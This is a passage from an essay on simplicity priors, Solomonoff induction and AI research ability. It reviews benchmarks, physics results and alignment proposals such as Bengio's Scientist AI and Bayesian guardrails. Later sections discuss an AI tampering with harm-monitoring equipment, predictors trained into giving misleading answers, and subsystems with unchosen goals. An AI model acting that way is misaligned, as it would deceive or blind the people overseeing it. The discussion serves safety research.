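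This result shows that random computation can teach a network something useful about human text, but it is weaker evidence that the network approximates Solomonoff's predictor. On most of the artificial tests, Bloem's transformer did no better than the character counts. One test consisted of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse, over and over. A very short program captures that pattern, so a good approximation to Solomonoff induction should learn it quickly, but the transformer didn't. Bloem calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement.

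*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) includes a theorem that explains how a network can do well on average and still fail on particular patterns. Suppose a network's total log loss, averaged over its training mixture, is within η bits of the ideal. For a source with weight w in the mixture, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most on the order of log(1/w), but the network's can be larger by about η/w. If η is 0.01, this extra error can be about 10 for a source with a weight of one in a thousand, and about ten million for a weight of one in a billion.

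The proof uses a hypothetical network that predicts perfectly except after one rare opening, where it guesses at random. If the opening has a probability of one in a billion, each bad guess adds at most a billionth of a bit to the average loss, so an allowance of 0.01 bits permits ten million of them. The extra error, averaged over all sources by weight, is only on the order of η, and no benchmark drawn from the same mixture would reveal the problem. Li and Teng point out that extra training on a neglected family of tasks reduces the risk. A scientist hoping to apply such a network to a new kind of phenomenon would have to worry about this risk, because new phenomena are likely to be rare in the training data.

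### Does anyone have to write the prior down?

These experiments are strong evidence, at least for prediction, against the third claim, that the bias must be an explicit formal prior. Networks generalise well with a bias that came from their architecture and that nobody wrote down. A defender of the claim could answer that Mingard and colleagues' network does have a formal prior, defined by random draws of its weights. But then every network with random starting weights has one, and designers would satisfy the claim without doing anything further.

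The case for writing a prior down is stronger when it rests on people's need to predict what a model will do. Anyone can work out from Wilson's penalty, before fitting anything, that it will fit a straight line to points that lie on one. But Teney and colleagues had to build special test images to discover which half of a picture their network was using. Even for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, measuring the prior took a hundred million draws, which covered only the most common functions.

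Measuring a large language model's bias at the start of training would also miss much of what matters, because the model learns further preferences from its data. Bloem's transformer had already learned from other data, so it started training on Wikipedia with a different bias from an untrained network of the same design. A model trained on millions of scientific papers likewise applies the preferences it learned from them to new problems. The practical way to identify those preferences is to give the model scientific problems and see which hypotheses it chooses.

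## How AI systems treat simplicity in scientific tasks

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested which explanations language models prefer by asking them to explain a few facts about small invented worlds. In one question, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, and Jerry is a dalpist of no stated kind. All three are rainy. The expected explanation is that dalpists are rainy. A model could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy, which explains the same observations with three hypotheses instead of one.

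A program generates each world as a tree of categories with members and properties. It hides some facts, then produces observations from which a solver could work them out. The nonsense nouns stop a model from relying on what it has learned about real animals. Taller trees make harder questions. In questions with several hidden facts, a one-level world averages about 9 stated facts and 3 hidden ones, and a four-level world averages about 47 stated and between 6 and 7 hidden.

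An answer is weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it matches the hidden facts exactly. It also gets a quality score:

quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per hidden fact

A "use" is one appearance of a hypothesis in the explanation of an observation. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0. In the example, "dalpists are rainy" has three uses. The answer with the three narrower hypotheses uses each of them once, so it scores 1/3.

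Sun and Saparov checked this quality score against human judgement. Three people with graduate degrees in science or engineering picked the best of three candidate answers to each of 100 questions. The score matched the majority's choice 79% of the time, while a rule based on answer length matched it 51% of the time. The three raters had instructions to prefer concise answers, but evidently did not judge conciseness by length alone.

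### Valid explanations, but too many hypotheses

The main experiments used five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. With one hidden fact and a one-level tree, every model was strongly correct more than 80% of the time. With several hidden facts, adding a second level to the tree reduced accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3 to 3.5. On four-level trees, each model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low. Common errors included adding a rule that another rule already implied, reversing a rule, and offering an observation as its own explanation.

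Adding eight worked examples to the prompt improved strong accuracy and quality on the taller trees when the examples were as complex as the question. Examples with one-level trees made no significant difference.

A revised version of the paper adds o3 (2025) and GPT-5.4 (2026), both trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They consistently beat Llama 3, and on shallow trees they often explained the observations almost perfectly. Their strong accuracy was notably lower and fell faster as the trees grew. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because GPT-5.4 differs from Llama 3 in many other ways. Training a small model directly on questions of this kind raised its strong accuracy by 11% on one-level trees but only 1.5% on four-level ones. GPT-5.4 is several releases old, so these results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

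A low quality score also does not prove that a model reasons badly. The broad rule that dalpists are rainy implies that rompuses, sarpers and Jerry are rainy too, so it cannot be more probable than those three narrow hypotheses together. It also adds a prediction about gergits, which nobody has observed. Popper made the same kind of argument against Jeffreys's prior. The broad rule becomes the better answer if we read each answer as a complete list of what the program hid and know that the program tends to hide broad rules. The paper's sample prompts do not include this information, only a request for hypotheses that explain all the observations.

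Sun and Saparov conclude that current models fall short of "human-level parsimony". But the people in their study chose between ready-made answers instead of producing their own, so there is no human score to compare with.

### Weighting a model's hypotheses by length

If a language model proposes too many hypotheses, a formula could do the weighing. Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, tried this with GPT-4 on puzzles from a collection called Mini-ARC. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, five cells by five, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. GPT-4 proposed several rules in English, and each rule got a weight proportional to

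simplicity × accuracy

Accuracy is the share of cells that the rule gets right in the examples. Simplicity decreases linearly with the length of the rule's text, from 1 for the shortest rule to about 0 for the longest. The system then predicted each cell of a new grid by a weighted vote. For comparison, the researchers used Bayesian model averaging, which gave every rule the same prior and weighted it by the likelihood of the examples.

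| Puzzle | Rules proposed | Cells right, Solomonoff-style weights | Cells right, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns shift in alternating directions | 6 | 64% | 48% |
| Shape moves to the centre | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Alternating columns again | 20 | 60% | 64% |

The formal weights predicted 56 of the 75 cells correctly, and the equal priors predicted 53. The difference is too small to show that the formal weights improved prediction. The two methods also measured fit differently, one by accuracy and the other by likelihood, so even a large difference might not have been due to simplicity. A fair test would use the same measure of fit for both methods and change only the prior.

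The weights also penalized length much less than Solomonoff's prior does. If the shortest rule has 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the longest has 60, a rule of 40 tokens gets half the simplicity score of the shortest. Under Solomonoff's prior, 20 extra bits cut a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million, and a token usually takes several bits. Barber and colleagues value their method's caution, which can help when every rule on the list is wrong. On the puzzle that both methods solved, that caution led their method to give correct cells a probability of about 0.8, compared with 0.96 or more under equal priors.

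The list of rules mattered more than the weights. None of the six rules for the column puzzle mentioned that odd and even columns behave differently, and a prior can't select a rule that isn't on the list. A current model would probably propose better rules than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same family.

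### Searching for equations

Symbolic regression is a method with an explicit preference for simplicity that scientists already use. A program receives a table of measurements and searches for an equation that fits them. It builds candidates from variables, constants and a list of permitted operations, such as addition, powers and sines. Many programs keep a population of candidate equations, discard the worst, and make new ones by changing a part of a good equation or swapping parts between two of them. Each candidate gets a score such as

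score = average squared error + λ × length

where a lower score is better. The number λ sets how much error an equation has to remove to justify each extra symbol.

Suppose the program has the readings 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, and λ is 0.1 per character. Doubling takes three characters and misses the last reading by 1, so its average squared error is 0.2 and its score is 0.5. The cake formula fits perfectly but takes twelve characters, so it scores 1.2 and the program selects doubling. If the next reading is 26, doubling misses it by 6 and its score rises to about 6.5. The cake formula still fits perfectly and scores 1.2, so the program now selects it.

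This penalty is closely related to a formal prior. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then the equation that minimises

total squared error / (2σ²) + 0.69 × length in bits

is the one with the highest posterior probability under a prior of 2^−length. In practice, scientists often do not know σ and choose λ by testing equations on data they have held back. Some programs avoid choosing λ at all. They report the best equation of each length and leave a person to decide which extra terms are worth having, so the last step is a heuristic judgement.

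BACON, an older program that King describes, worked without a complexity penalty. Patrick Langley and colleagues built it to rediscover scientific laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. For example, suppose D is a planet's distance from the Sun and P is the time it takes to go round, in units of the Earth's distance and year. For Jupiter, D is 5.2 and P is 11.86, so D/P is 0.44, D²/P is 2.28 and D³/P² is 1.00. All three are 1 for the Earth, so only D³/P² is the same for both planets. Kepler's third law is that this ratio is the same for every planet. A search of this kind favours simple laws because it tries simple combinations first.

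The list of permitted operations determines which equations count as simple, as the choice of language does in a description-length prior. A program that has sines on its list will find a short equation for a tide, while a program without them will find a long equation or none. King thinks nobody has yet worked out how a machine can change its own language and invent concepts its designers did not supply.

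Explicit preferences have worked within those limits. Liu and colleagues list several "AI physicist" programs that have recovered laws in symbolic form, often for systems more complicated than a planet's orbit, and attribute their success to stronger built-in assumptions than a transformer has. The programs' designers generally knew what kind of law they were looking for, which made it much easier to choose the right assumptions.

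### Good forecasts without a law

The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits had no built-in preference for simplicity. Symbolic regression on its force predictions revealed strange laws of gravity that differed from sample to sample. Each law might be fairly simple on its own, but one law that covers every solar system is simpler than a different law for each sample. The training did not reward this overall simplicity, because the network only had to predict the next positions.

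Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, called an inductive bias probe. They repeatedly train a network a little further on small invented data sets and check how it fills in the missing answers. In the board game Othello, for example, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers give every position a random label of 0 or 1 and train the network on a few labelled sequences. If the network has learned to use the board position, it should give the same answer for two sequences that end in the same position, and often different answers for sequences that end in different positions.

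Networks trained on Othello moves did poorly on this test. They tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even when the boards differed. The list of legal moves leaves out part of the board, but it is all a network needs to name a legal next move. A preference for the simplest adequate solution may therefore have led the networks away from the fuller theory, which the training task did not require. Networks that did better on the test also did better when the researchers trained them on new tasks that depended on the board.

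Liu and colleagues traced part of the orbit network's failure to how it received positions. The original design cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each one a random code, so the network had to learn from data which intervals were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a law of gravity requires accurate distances. Their experiments with a simpler wave imply that doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map of the intervals. Plain coordinates avoid this problem but let small errors build up from step to step, so the researchers also added noise to the training inputs.

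They shortened the network's memory because they knew that Newton's law needs only the current position and the previous one. Someone studying an unknown system would not know how much of the past matters and would have to try several lengths of memory. All three changes add explicit assumptions about space and time, and none requires a general measure of simplicity.

### A formula guessed from four cases

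In one documented case, a language model conjectured a simple general formula that was new and turned out to be right. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied interactions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, in which one gluon has one spin orientation and all the others have the opposite one. They wanted the amplitude, a quantity from which physicists calculate the probability of an interaction. According to a textbook argument, this amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation, but the argument fails when the particles' momenta line up in a special way.

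The physicists worked out the cases of three, four, five and six gluons by hand and got expressions with 1, 2, 8 and 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these for the situation in which one gluon decays into all the others. It then proposed a formula for any number of gluons, n:

amplitude = product of (s_m + t_m) / 2, for m from 2 to n − 1

Here s_m is +1 or −1 depending on the momenta of gluon m and the next one, and t_m is +1 or −1 depending on the momentum of gluon 1 and the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Every factor is 1, 0 or −1, so the amplitude is too.

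According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal version of the model then worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that the physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

GPT-5.2 Pro had to find a formula for all n from four cases, much like someone asked to continue the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8. In Moser's circle problem, the sequence starts 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 but continues with 31, so even five cases can suggest the wrong rule. The physicists had a proof of the formula, so they did not have to trust the model's preference for short formulas or justify a simplicity prior.

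They also had a specific reason to expect a short formula. In this part of physics, long sums often simplify to short expressions, and in 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a single-term expression for a related gluon amplitude. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, whom OpenAI quotes, says that finding such formulas is fiddly work that had long seemed suitable for computers. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, and finds a similar simplification. For five particles, the full expression has 44 terms, but in a special region it reduces to a product of three short factors. Expecting a simple formula was reasonable because of a fact about the subject, which is the kind of justification Norton and Sober ask for.

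Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) calls the gluon formula a new result but asks how far the method generalises. The method should work best on questions that a proof can settle. The formula follows from a theory of gluons that physicists already accept, so nobody had to choose between rival theories of nature.

### Calculating and choosing experiments

Developers of general language models do not give them a hand-written prior over scientific hypotheses, yet the best models of 2026 do very well at some kinds of research. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer that is hard to guess. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with access to the web, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without it. Several of its answers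 looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

One of the problems requires the solver to find equations that physicists had worked out for a five-dimensional black hole model, adapt them to four dimensions, and solve them numerically. This is difficult, but the solver only has to work out the consequences of a given theory. A system could do that perfectly without being able to tell which of two theories deserves more belief.

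The problem that neither Astra nor any other model solved goes in the opposite direction. It gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it, which is closer to finding a law from data. But a single problem is weak evidence, and Chandra and colleagues say its solution involves some play on the terms in the question.

They acknowledge that their test leaves out the early stages of research, in which physicists construct a theory and decide what to ask of it before arriving at a definite calculation. They also say that, in their experience, current agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and that when asked for new problems, agents concentrate on details that people find uninteresting. They did not measure either tendency. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 problems, comes a little closer to theory-building. In 43 of them, the solver has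 to work out what happens when the assumptions of a published result change. Models' remaining failures there involve theoretical structure and missing arguments as well as algebra. But the question specifies the new assumptions, so the solver does not have to choose them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The AI system decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one powerful chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard. A model that needed 10 hours of computing to reach a result that took the expert 20 was counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence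 interval 1.15 to 4.37). The average attempt cost about $280 for the model and about $9,100 for an expert.

This is strong evidence that a system can plan experiments well without an explicit simplicity prior. It is weaker evidence about choosing theories, because every submission gets a score on test data, usually within minutes. A researcher choosing between two methods can see which scored higher. Scientists with two theories that fit all the data equally well have no such score, and that is when a prior matters most. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

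None of the 540 submissions by 18 models contained a component that was missing from the existing literature, nor did any of the experts' submissions. Most submissions combined or adjusted known methods.

A preference for simplicity does play a role in one decision, whether a small improvement is real. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment several times to see how much the results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. In effect, they assumed that a change did nothing until the data showed otherwise. Models were worse at this. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

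## Why alignment researchers wanted a formal prior

The AI systems that do well on research tasks got their preferences among hypotheses from their design and training, and nobody wrote those preferences down. Some alignment researchers expected this years ago but still wanted a formal prior, because they doubted that people could otherwise have good grounds to trust a machine that reasons better than people do.

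*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing is not enough, because a capable search process can find solutions its designers never imagined. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It passed the test, but would presumably have failed without those computers nearby.

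Alignment researchers want a precise statement of the problem an AI should solve and an explanation of why a given system will solve it. They can't give the explanation until someone builds the system, but they can work on the statement now. For a system that learns about the world, the statement includes a prior.

### A learner inside its own world

Solomonoff's predictor receives bits from an environment that is otherwise separate from it, and it is scored on how well it predicts the next bit. To justify the predictor's preference for simple environments, Soares and Fallenstein say only that the simplest hypothesis that predicts the data is generally correct.

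A real AI runs on a computer inside the environment it is trying to understand. The problem of learning about an environment from inside it is called naturalised induction. Soares and Fallenstein ask what exactly the problem is, which environments contain a given learner, what simplicity prior to use over those environments, and how to score the learner.

Solomonoff's answers don't carry over to a learner that is part of the world it reasons about. His prior gives high weight to a world that consists only of an endless row of 0s, but no learner could exist there. A learner that knows it is part of the world should exclude such worlds before seeing any data, and it is unclear how to measure the simplicity of the worlds that remain.

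The separation also prevents the predictor from accounting for some kinds of error. If the fifth number in the puzzle reads 15, Solomonoff's predictor has hypotheses in which the counter missed one, because the counter is outside the predictor, but it has none in which the hardware that calculates its probabilities is faulty.

A third difficulty is that an agent is too small to hold a complete model of a world that contains it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such a model would have to include a complete model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself. The agent's hypotheses therefore leave out the real world, and Solomonoff's guarantees compare the predictor only with the hypotheses it considers. Even his ideal predictor has this problem. It considers only computable worlds but is itself uncomputable, so it gives no weight to worlds that contain predictors like itself.

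### The chess analogy

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that a machine can carry out an algebraic calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal mechanical player that would list every possible move, every reply, and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best first move.

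No computer can list all those games, which Shannon estimated at about 10^120. But the idea gives every position a definite value: a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. A rule of thumb such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" estimates that value, and programmers can check it in endgames small enough to search completely. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without this idea, and they want a similar ideal for reasoning in general. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) also compares the universal prior's role in induction to that of a brute-force search that plays perfect chess.

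An ideal would also help people delegate research to AI. Soares and Fallenstein note that someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference could ask a machine for better and better approximations to it. Someone who had never heard of probability theory could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would struggle to tell whether the machine had found any.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, argues that we are less confused about a problem once we can write code that would solve it on an infinitely powerful computer. The commenter gjm objects that Shannon's chess program needs an absurd but finite amount of computing, while Solomonoff's method needs an infinite amount, so a skeptic could still say that no possible machine reasons that way. Shannon also described a chess program that needs less computing, and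 even a machine made of gears could look a couple of moves ahead and beat some beginners. According to gjm, a version of Solomonoff's method restricted to programs of limited length would either be useless or need more computing than the observable universe could supply.

Another commenter replies that OEIS, the encyclopedia that lists the cake numbers, is in effect a useful, abridged Solomonoff inductor. But OEIS is useful because people have filled it with sequences they found interesting. Its usefulness is evidence that a good list of hypotheses is valuable, but little evidence about whether to weight them by length.

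A third commenter compares the method to sorting a list by trying every possible order, which could take 2.4 × 10^18 attempts for 20 items and reveals nothing about how a practical sorting program works. The reply is that even a wasteful method is much better than none.

That is fair for sorting and chess, where the ideal has only one answer. The rules of chess, for example, fix the value of each position. But a Solomonoff predictor's output depends on its universal computer, so two ideal predictors can differ on whether 15 or 16 comes next. Anyone checking a heuristic against the ideal must therefore first choose which ideal predictor it should match. This seems a more serious weakness in the analogy than the infinite computation the ideal requires.

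### Dewey's objections

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led the funder Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety research, tried to reconstruct MIRI's case. Dewey and others spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions, but found this simple one the most convincing:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene in some systems once they are capable enough.
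2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. Designers should therefore start from such an account.

This argument is based on the general value of understanding what one is building, not on a prediction of any particular failure. Dewey compares it to the case for basic science, such as the work of Faraday and Maxwell.

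Dewey accepted the first premise and agreed that some mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they have no description of how it works that gives them confidence in it. But he doubted that a complete theory of ideal reasoning would provide that description. He knew of no case in which anyone had used such a theory to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. Solomonoff induction was the closest to such a theory, and it did not seem to have helped with any of this. A theory of ideal reasoning might also require too much computation to apply, or lose its attractive properties once approximated. One might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how it could fail.

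The theory also had few supporters among AI researchers. Dewey counted this as evidence against it, though he thought MIRI's unusual way of writing might explain part of the lack of interest. He thought training AI systems directly on examples of human reasoning and on people's approval or disapproval was more promising. He put the chance that a mature theory would significantly help at about 20% if little other alignment research was done, and at about 10% once he accounted for the alternatives. A 10% chance can be worth funding when the stakes are this high, so his estimates mainly bear on how much priority the theory should get.

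The objection about precedent is still reasonable. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on random programs, which is among the most direct applications of Solomonoff's theory to modern AI, and the networks became slightly more accurate on some algorithmic tasks. This improved their capability, but Dewey was asking for help finding or preventing faults.

### Capable systems without the theory

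Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, made the worry more specific by distinguishing top-level reasoning, which a system's designers understand as an algorithm, from subsystem reasoning, which the top level produces but the designers do not understand. In the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the search through possible moves is top-level reasoning, and whatever the trained network does to pick out promising moves is subsystem reasoning. If powerful reasoning about consequences first appears in a subsystem, the argument goes, it will probably have goals that nobody chose. Solomonoff induction itself carries this risk, since some of the programs it weighs could contain reasoners with their own goals.

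In the discussion that followed, Soares said he expected that people could build AI systems capable enough to overpower everyone else without understanding the theory of good reasoning, and that such systems would be much harder to align. He rejected a reading of this argument in which designers would need the theory before they could build a highly capable AI, and said he would be considerably less worried if they did. The theory was meant to help designers put the important reasoning where people could inspect it.

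As Taylor explained it, the claim was only that any highly capable system must somewhere contain the core of good reasoning, which has a short description. Soares found this plausible but did not base his argument on it. Another commenter expected the reasoning in subsystems to be a pile of hacks with no simple and complete description. If that is right, a theory of ideal reasoning would be little help in understanding what such a system is doing.

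### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio and co-authors rely more directly on a formal prior in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions and have no goals of its own. A world model would generate theories that could explain the data, in proportion to their posterior probabilities. An inference machine would answer each question by averaging the predictions of those theories. In the long-term version, developers would train the system from scratch, because training on human text tends to make a system imitate people. This conflicts with Dewey's preference for learning from human reasoning.

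The prior over theories is Solomonoff's, based on description length. The paper calls the choice of language an important question and leaves it open.

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well and are equally long. One predicts that an action has a 20% chance of causing harm, and the other that it has none. An ordinary network might settle on either, but a Scientist AI should give them equal weight and report 10%. If the theory that predicts harm were ten bits longer, which is little more than one character in the calculator language used earlier, its weight would be about a thousandth of the other's and the estimate would fall to about 0.02%. A system that blocks actions with more than a 1% risk would stop the action at 10% and allow it at 0.02%.

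The paper offers a guarantee that training converges. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct posterior for the chosen prior, and more computing brings the system closer to it. But if the prior is bad, that posterior can still be a poor guide to the world. A system with limited computing may also miss good theories. The paper compares the search to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, and suggests giving the system all existing human theories to evaluate.

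Limited computing would also change which theories the system prefers. The equations of quantum physics are short, but using them to predict the behaviour of a large molecule takes an enormous amount of calculation. The inference machine would do this badly and underestimate how well the equations fit, so the system would turn to chemistry for large molecules and biology for organisms. Scientists sensibly do the same. But the system would then be relying on both the published prior and an unpublished preference for theories that need little computation, and anyone who audited only the published prior would miss part of its bias.

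### What a guarantee requires of the prior

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) had already proved a theorem about a guardrail, a check that blocks an AI's proposed action if the risk of harm looks too high. The guardrail has to allow for every plausible theory of the world because it isn't told which one is true.

If the true theory has prior probability w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior probability never falls below δw. The proof treats 1 divided by this posterior as the price of a share. Bayesian updating implies that the price never rises on average, so nobody can expect to profit by holding the share. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, someone could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling at that point, so the chance is at most δ. For example, if w is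 1/1,000 and δ is 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 1/20,000.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk that any of the remaining theories predicts. For example:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted risk of harm |
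|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.09 | 0.2% |
| C | 0.01 | 60% |

The average risk is about 0.7%. If α is 0.05, the guardrail discards theory C and reports a risk of 0.2%. If α is 0.005, it keeps C and reports 60%. The combined posterior is never more than 1, so if α is below δw, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true theory always stays on the list. When it does, the reported risk is at least as high as the true risk.

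The condition can require a very small α. Suppose the cake rule is the true theory, the prior is 2^−length and δ is 0.05. In the language with the letter c, the rule takes 8 bits, so any α below about 0.0002 is small enough. In the calculator language it takes 96 bits, so α has to be below about 6 × 10^−31. The guardrail would then have to account for almost any theory that predicts a disaster, and would block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems. They also hope to remove the need to give positive weight to a single theory that correctly describes the whole world.

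They tested the guardrail on a simulated device that had ten possible actions and exploded if the reward from an action was too high. The agent began with 1,024 theories about the rewards and gave each the same prior probability. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With middling values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk.

The guarantee requires an explicit prior that gives the truth a reasonable weight, but neither the theorem nor the experiment uses a preference for simplicity. With 1,024 candidates, giving each one equal weight is enough. A more ambitious system that considered infinitely many theories could not weight them all equally. It would have to favour some of them, and favouring those with short descriptions is one way to do that.

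Some questions about harm depend entirely on the prior. Suppose one theory predicts when harm will occur and another predicts when the monitoring equipment will record harm. As long as the equipment works, the two make the same predictions, so the odds between them stay the same, as they did for doubling and the cake rule after the first four numbers. The difference matters if an AI can tamper with the equipment. Bengio and colleagues see no reason to expect the first theory to end up more probable. Their guardrail can still help, because a small enough α keeps both theories on the list. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

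### What the 2026 work adds

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address two ways a Scientist AI could go wrong. One is absorbing false claims or human goals from its training text. They propose labelling most text as a record that somebody said something. The system would treat the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth accelerates upwards as a fact about what the Society said, and would judge the claim itself separately. They specify what the labelling has to achieve but give no algorithm for it.

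The other danger is that training produces a predictor that gives misleading answers in order to bring something about. To avoid this, the training process never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. At every stage of training, their main theorem then says:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose predictors are drawn at random from the starting distribution and grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues have not measured either number, but they argue that R is tiny because causing a difficult kind of harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards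 those errors.

The formal prior has a limited role in this theorem. Every causal model must have a positive prior probability, and at least one must be correct. A preference for short descriptions appears only as an example of a suitable prior. R depends on a different distribution, the one over predictors before training. For a neural network, that distribution is the kind of prior that Mingard and colleagues measured, so the proposal relies for safety on a bias that nobody has written down, even though it begins with a written prior.

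The theorem also measures danger relative to the posterior. If the posterior misses a hazard because of the prior or the data, a predictor that matches it perfectly will miss that hazard too. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a broad prior to make an agent cautious. The agent treats rewards as low as −L as possible, and a mentor takes over whenever its expected reward drops to −1 or below. Its prior can include every environment that a program can approximate from below, weighted by description length, so it can never rule out that some new event will bring a reward of −L from then on. If ordinary rewards are at most 1 and the agent gives this disaster a one-in-a-million chance, L has to be about two million to trigger the handover. A disaster that takes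 20 more bits to describe requires an L about a million times larger, so the protection is weakest against dangers that take more bits to describe.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also returns to MIRI's original question. It compares AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not expect the game to be simulating the player. The paper studies a variant of AIXI that has one universal prior over the whole sequence of actions and observations, so it predicts its own actions as well as what it observes.

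This variant can fail in a very simple world, where each observation repeats the agent's last action. For at least one sequence of actions, its forecasts never settle on that rule. This is partly because a hypothesis now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, even if it is wrong about the world. Suppose one hypothesis treats the actions as coin tosses and predicts that observations will always copy them. Another predicts the first 20 actions exactly, but also predicts that the copying will then stop. After 20 turns, the second hypothesis's weight relative to the first has grown by a factor of about a million, although both have predicted every observation correctly. The original AIXI would have left their relative weights unchanged.

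Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the forecasts are rescaled to add up to 1 at each step, the variant eventually learns any deterministic computable world, whatever actions it takes. They add that an adversary chooses the actions in the bad case, and that the agent might never choose them itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* addresses the problem that an agent's hypotheses may not include the world it is in. For example, two players might each have a list of strategies the other could use. The first player's best strategy may be missing from the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's best strategy, which may then be missing from the first player's list, and so on. The players need lists that already contain the strategies they would choose using those lists.

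The paper solves this with an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program can use it to check, for instance, whether the universal prior gives a probability above 0.7 that the next bit is 1. That prior covers all the programs that consult the oracle, so the oracle has to answer questions about itself. The paper proves that a consistent set of answers exists. An agent can then use a Solomonoff prior over universes, including ones that contain the agent. If the prior includes the real universe, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

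This oracle requires every agent to use the same prior and limits them to planning a fixed number of steps ahead. An older design, the reflective oracle, avoids both restrictions. Wyeth and Hutter favour it partly because a computer can approximate one version in the limit. They add that it still assumes unlimited computing power, so its implications for a self-improving AI are unclear.

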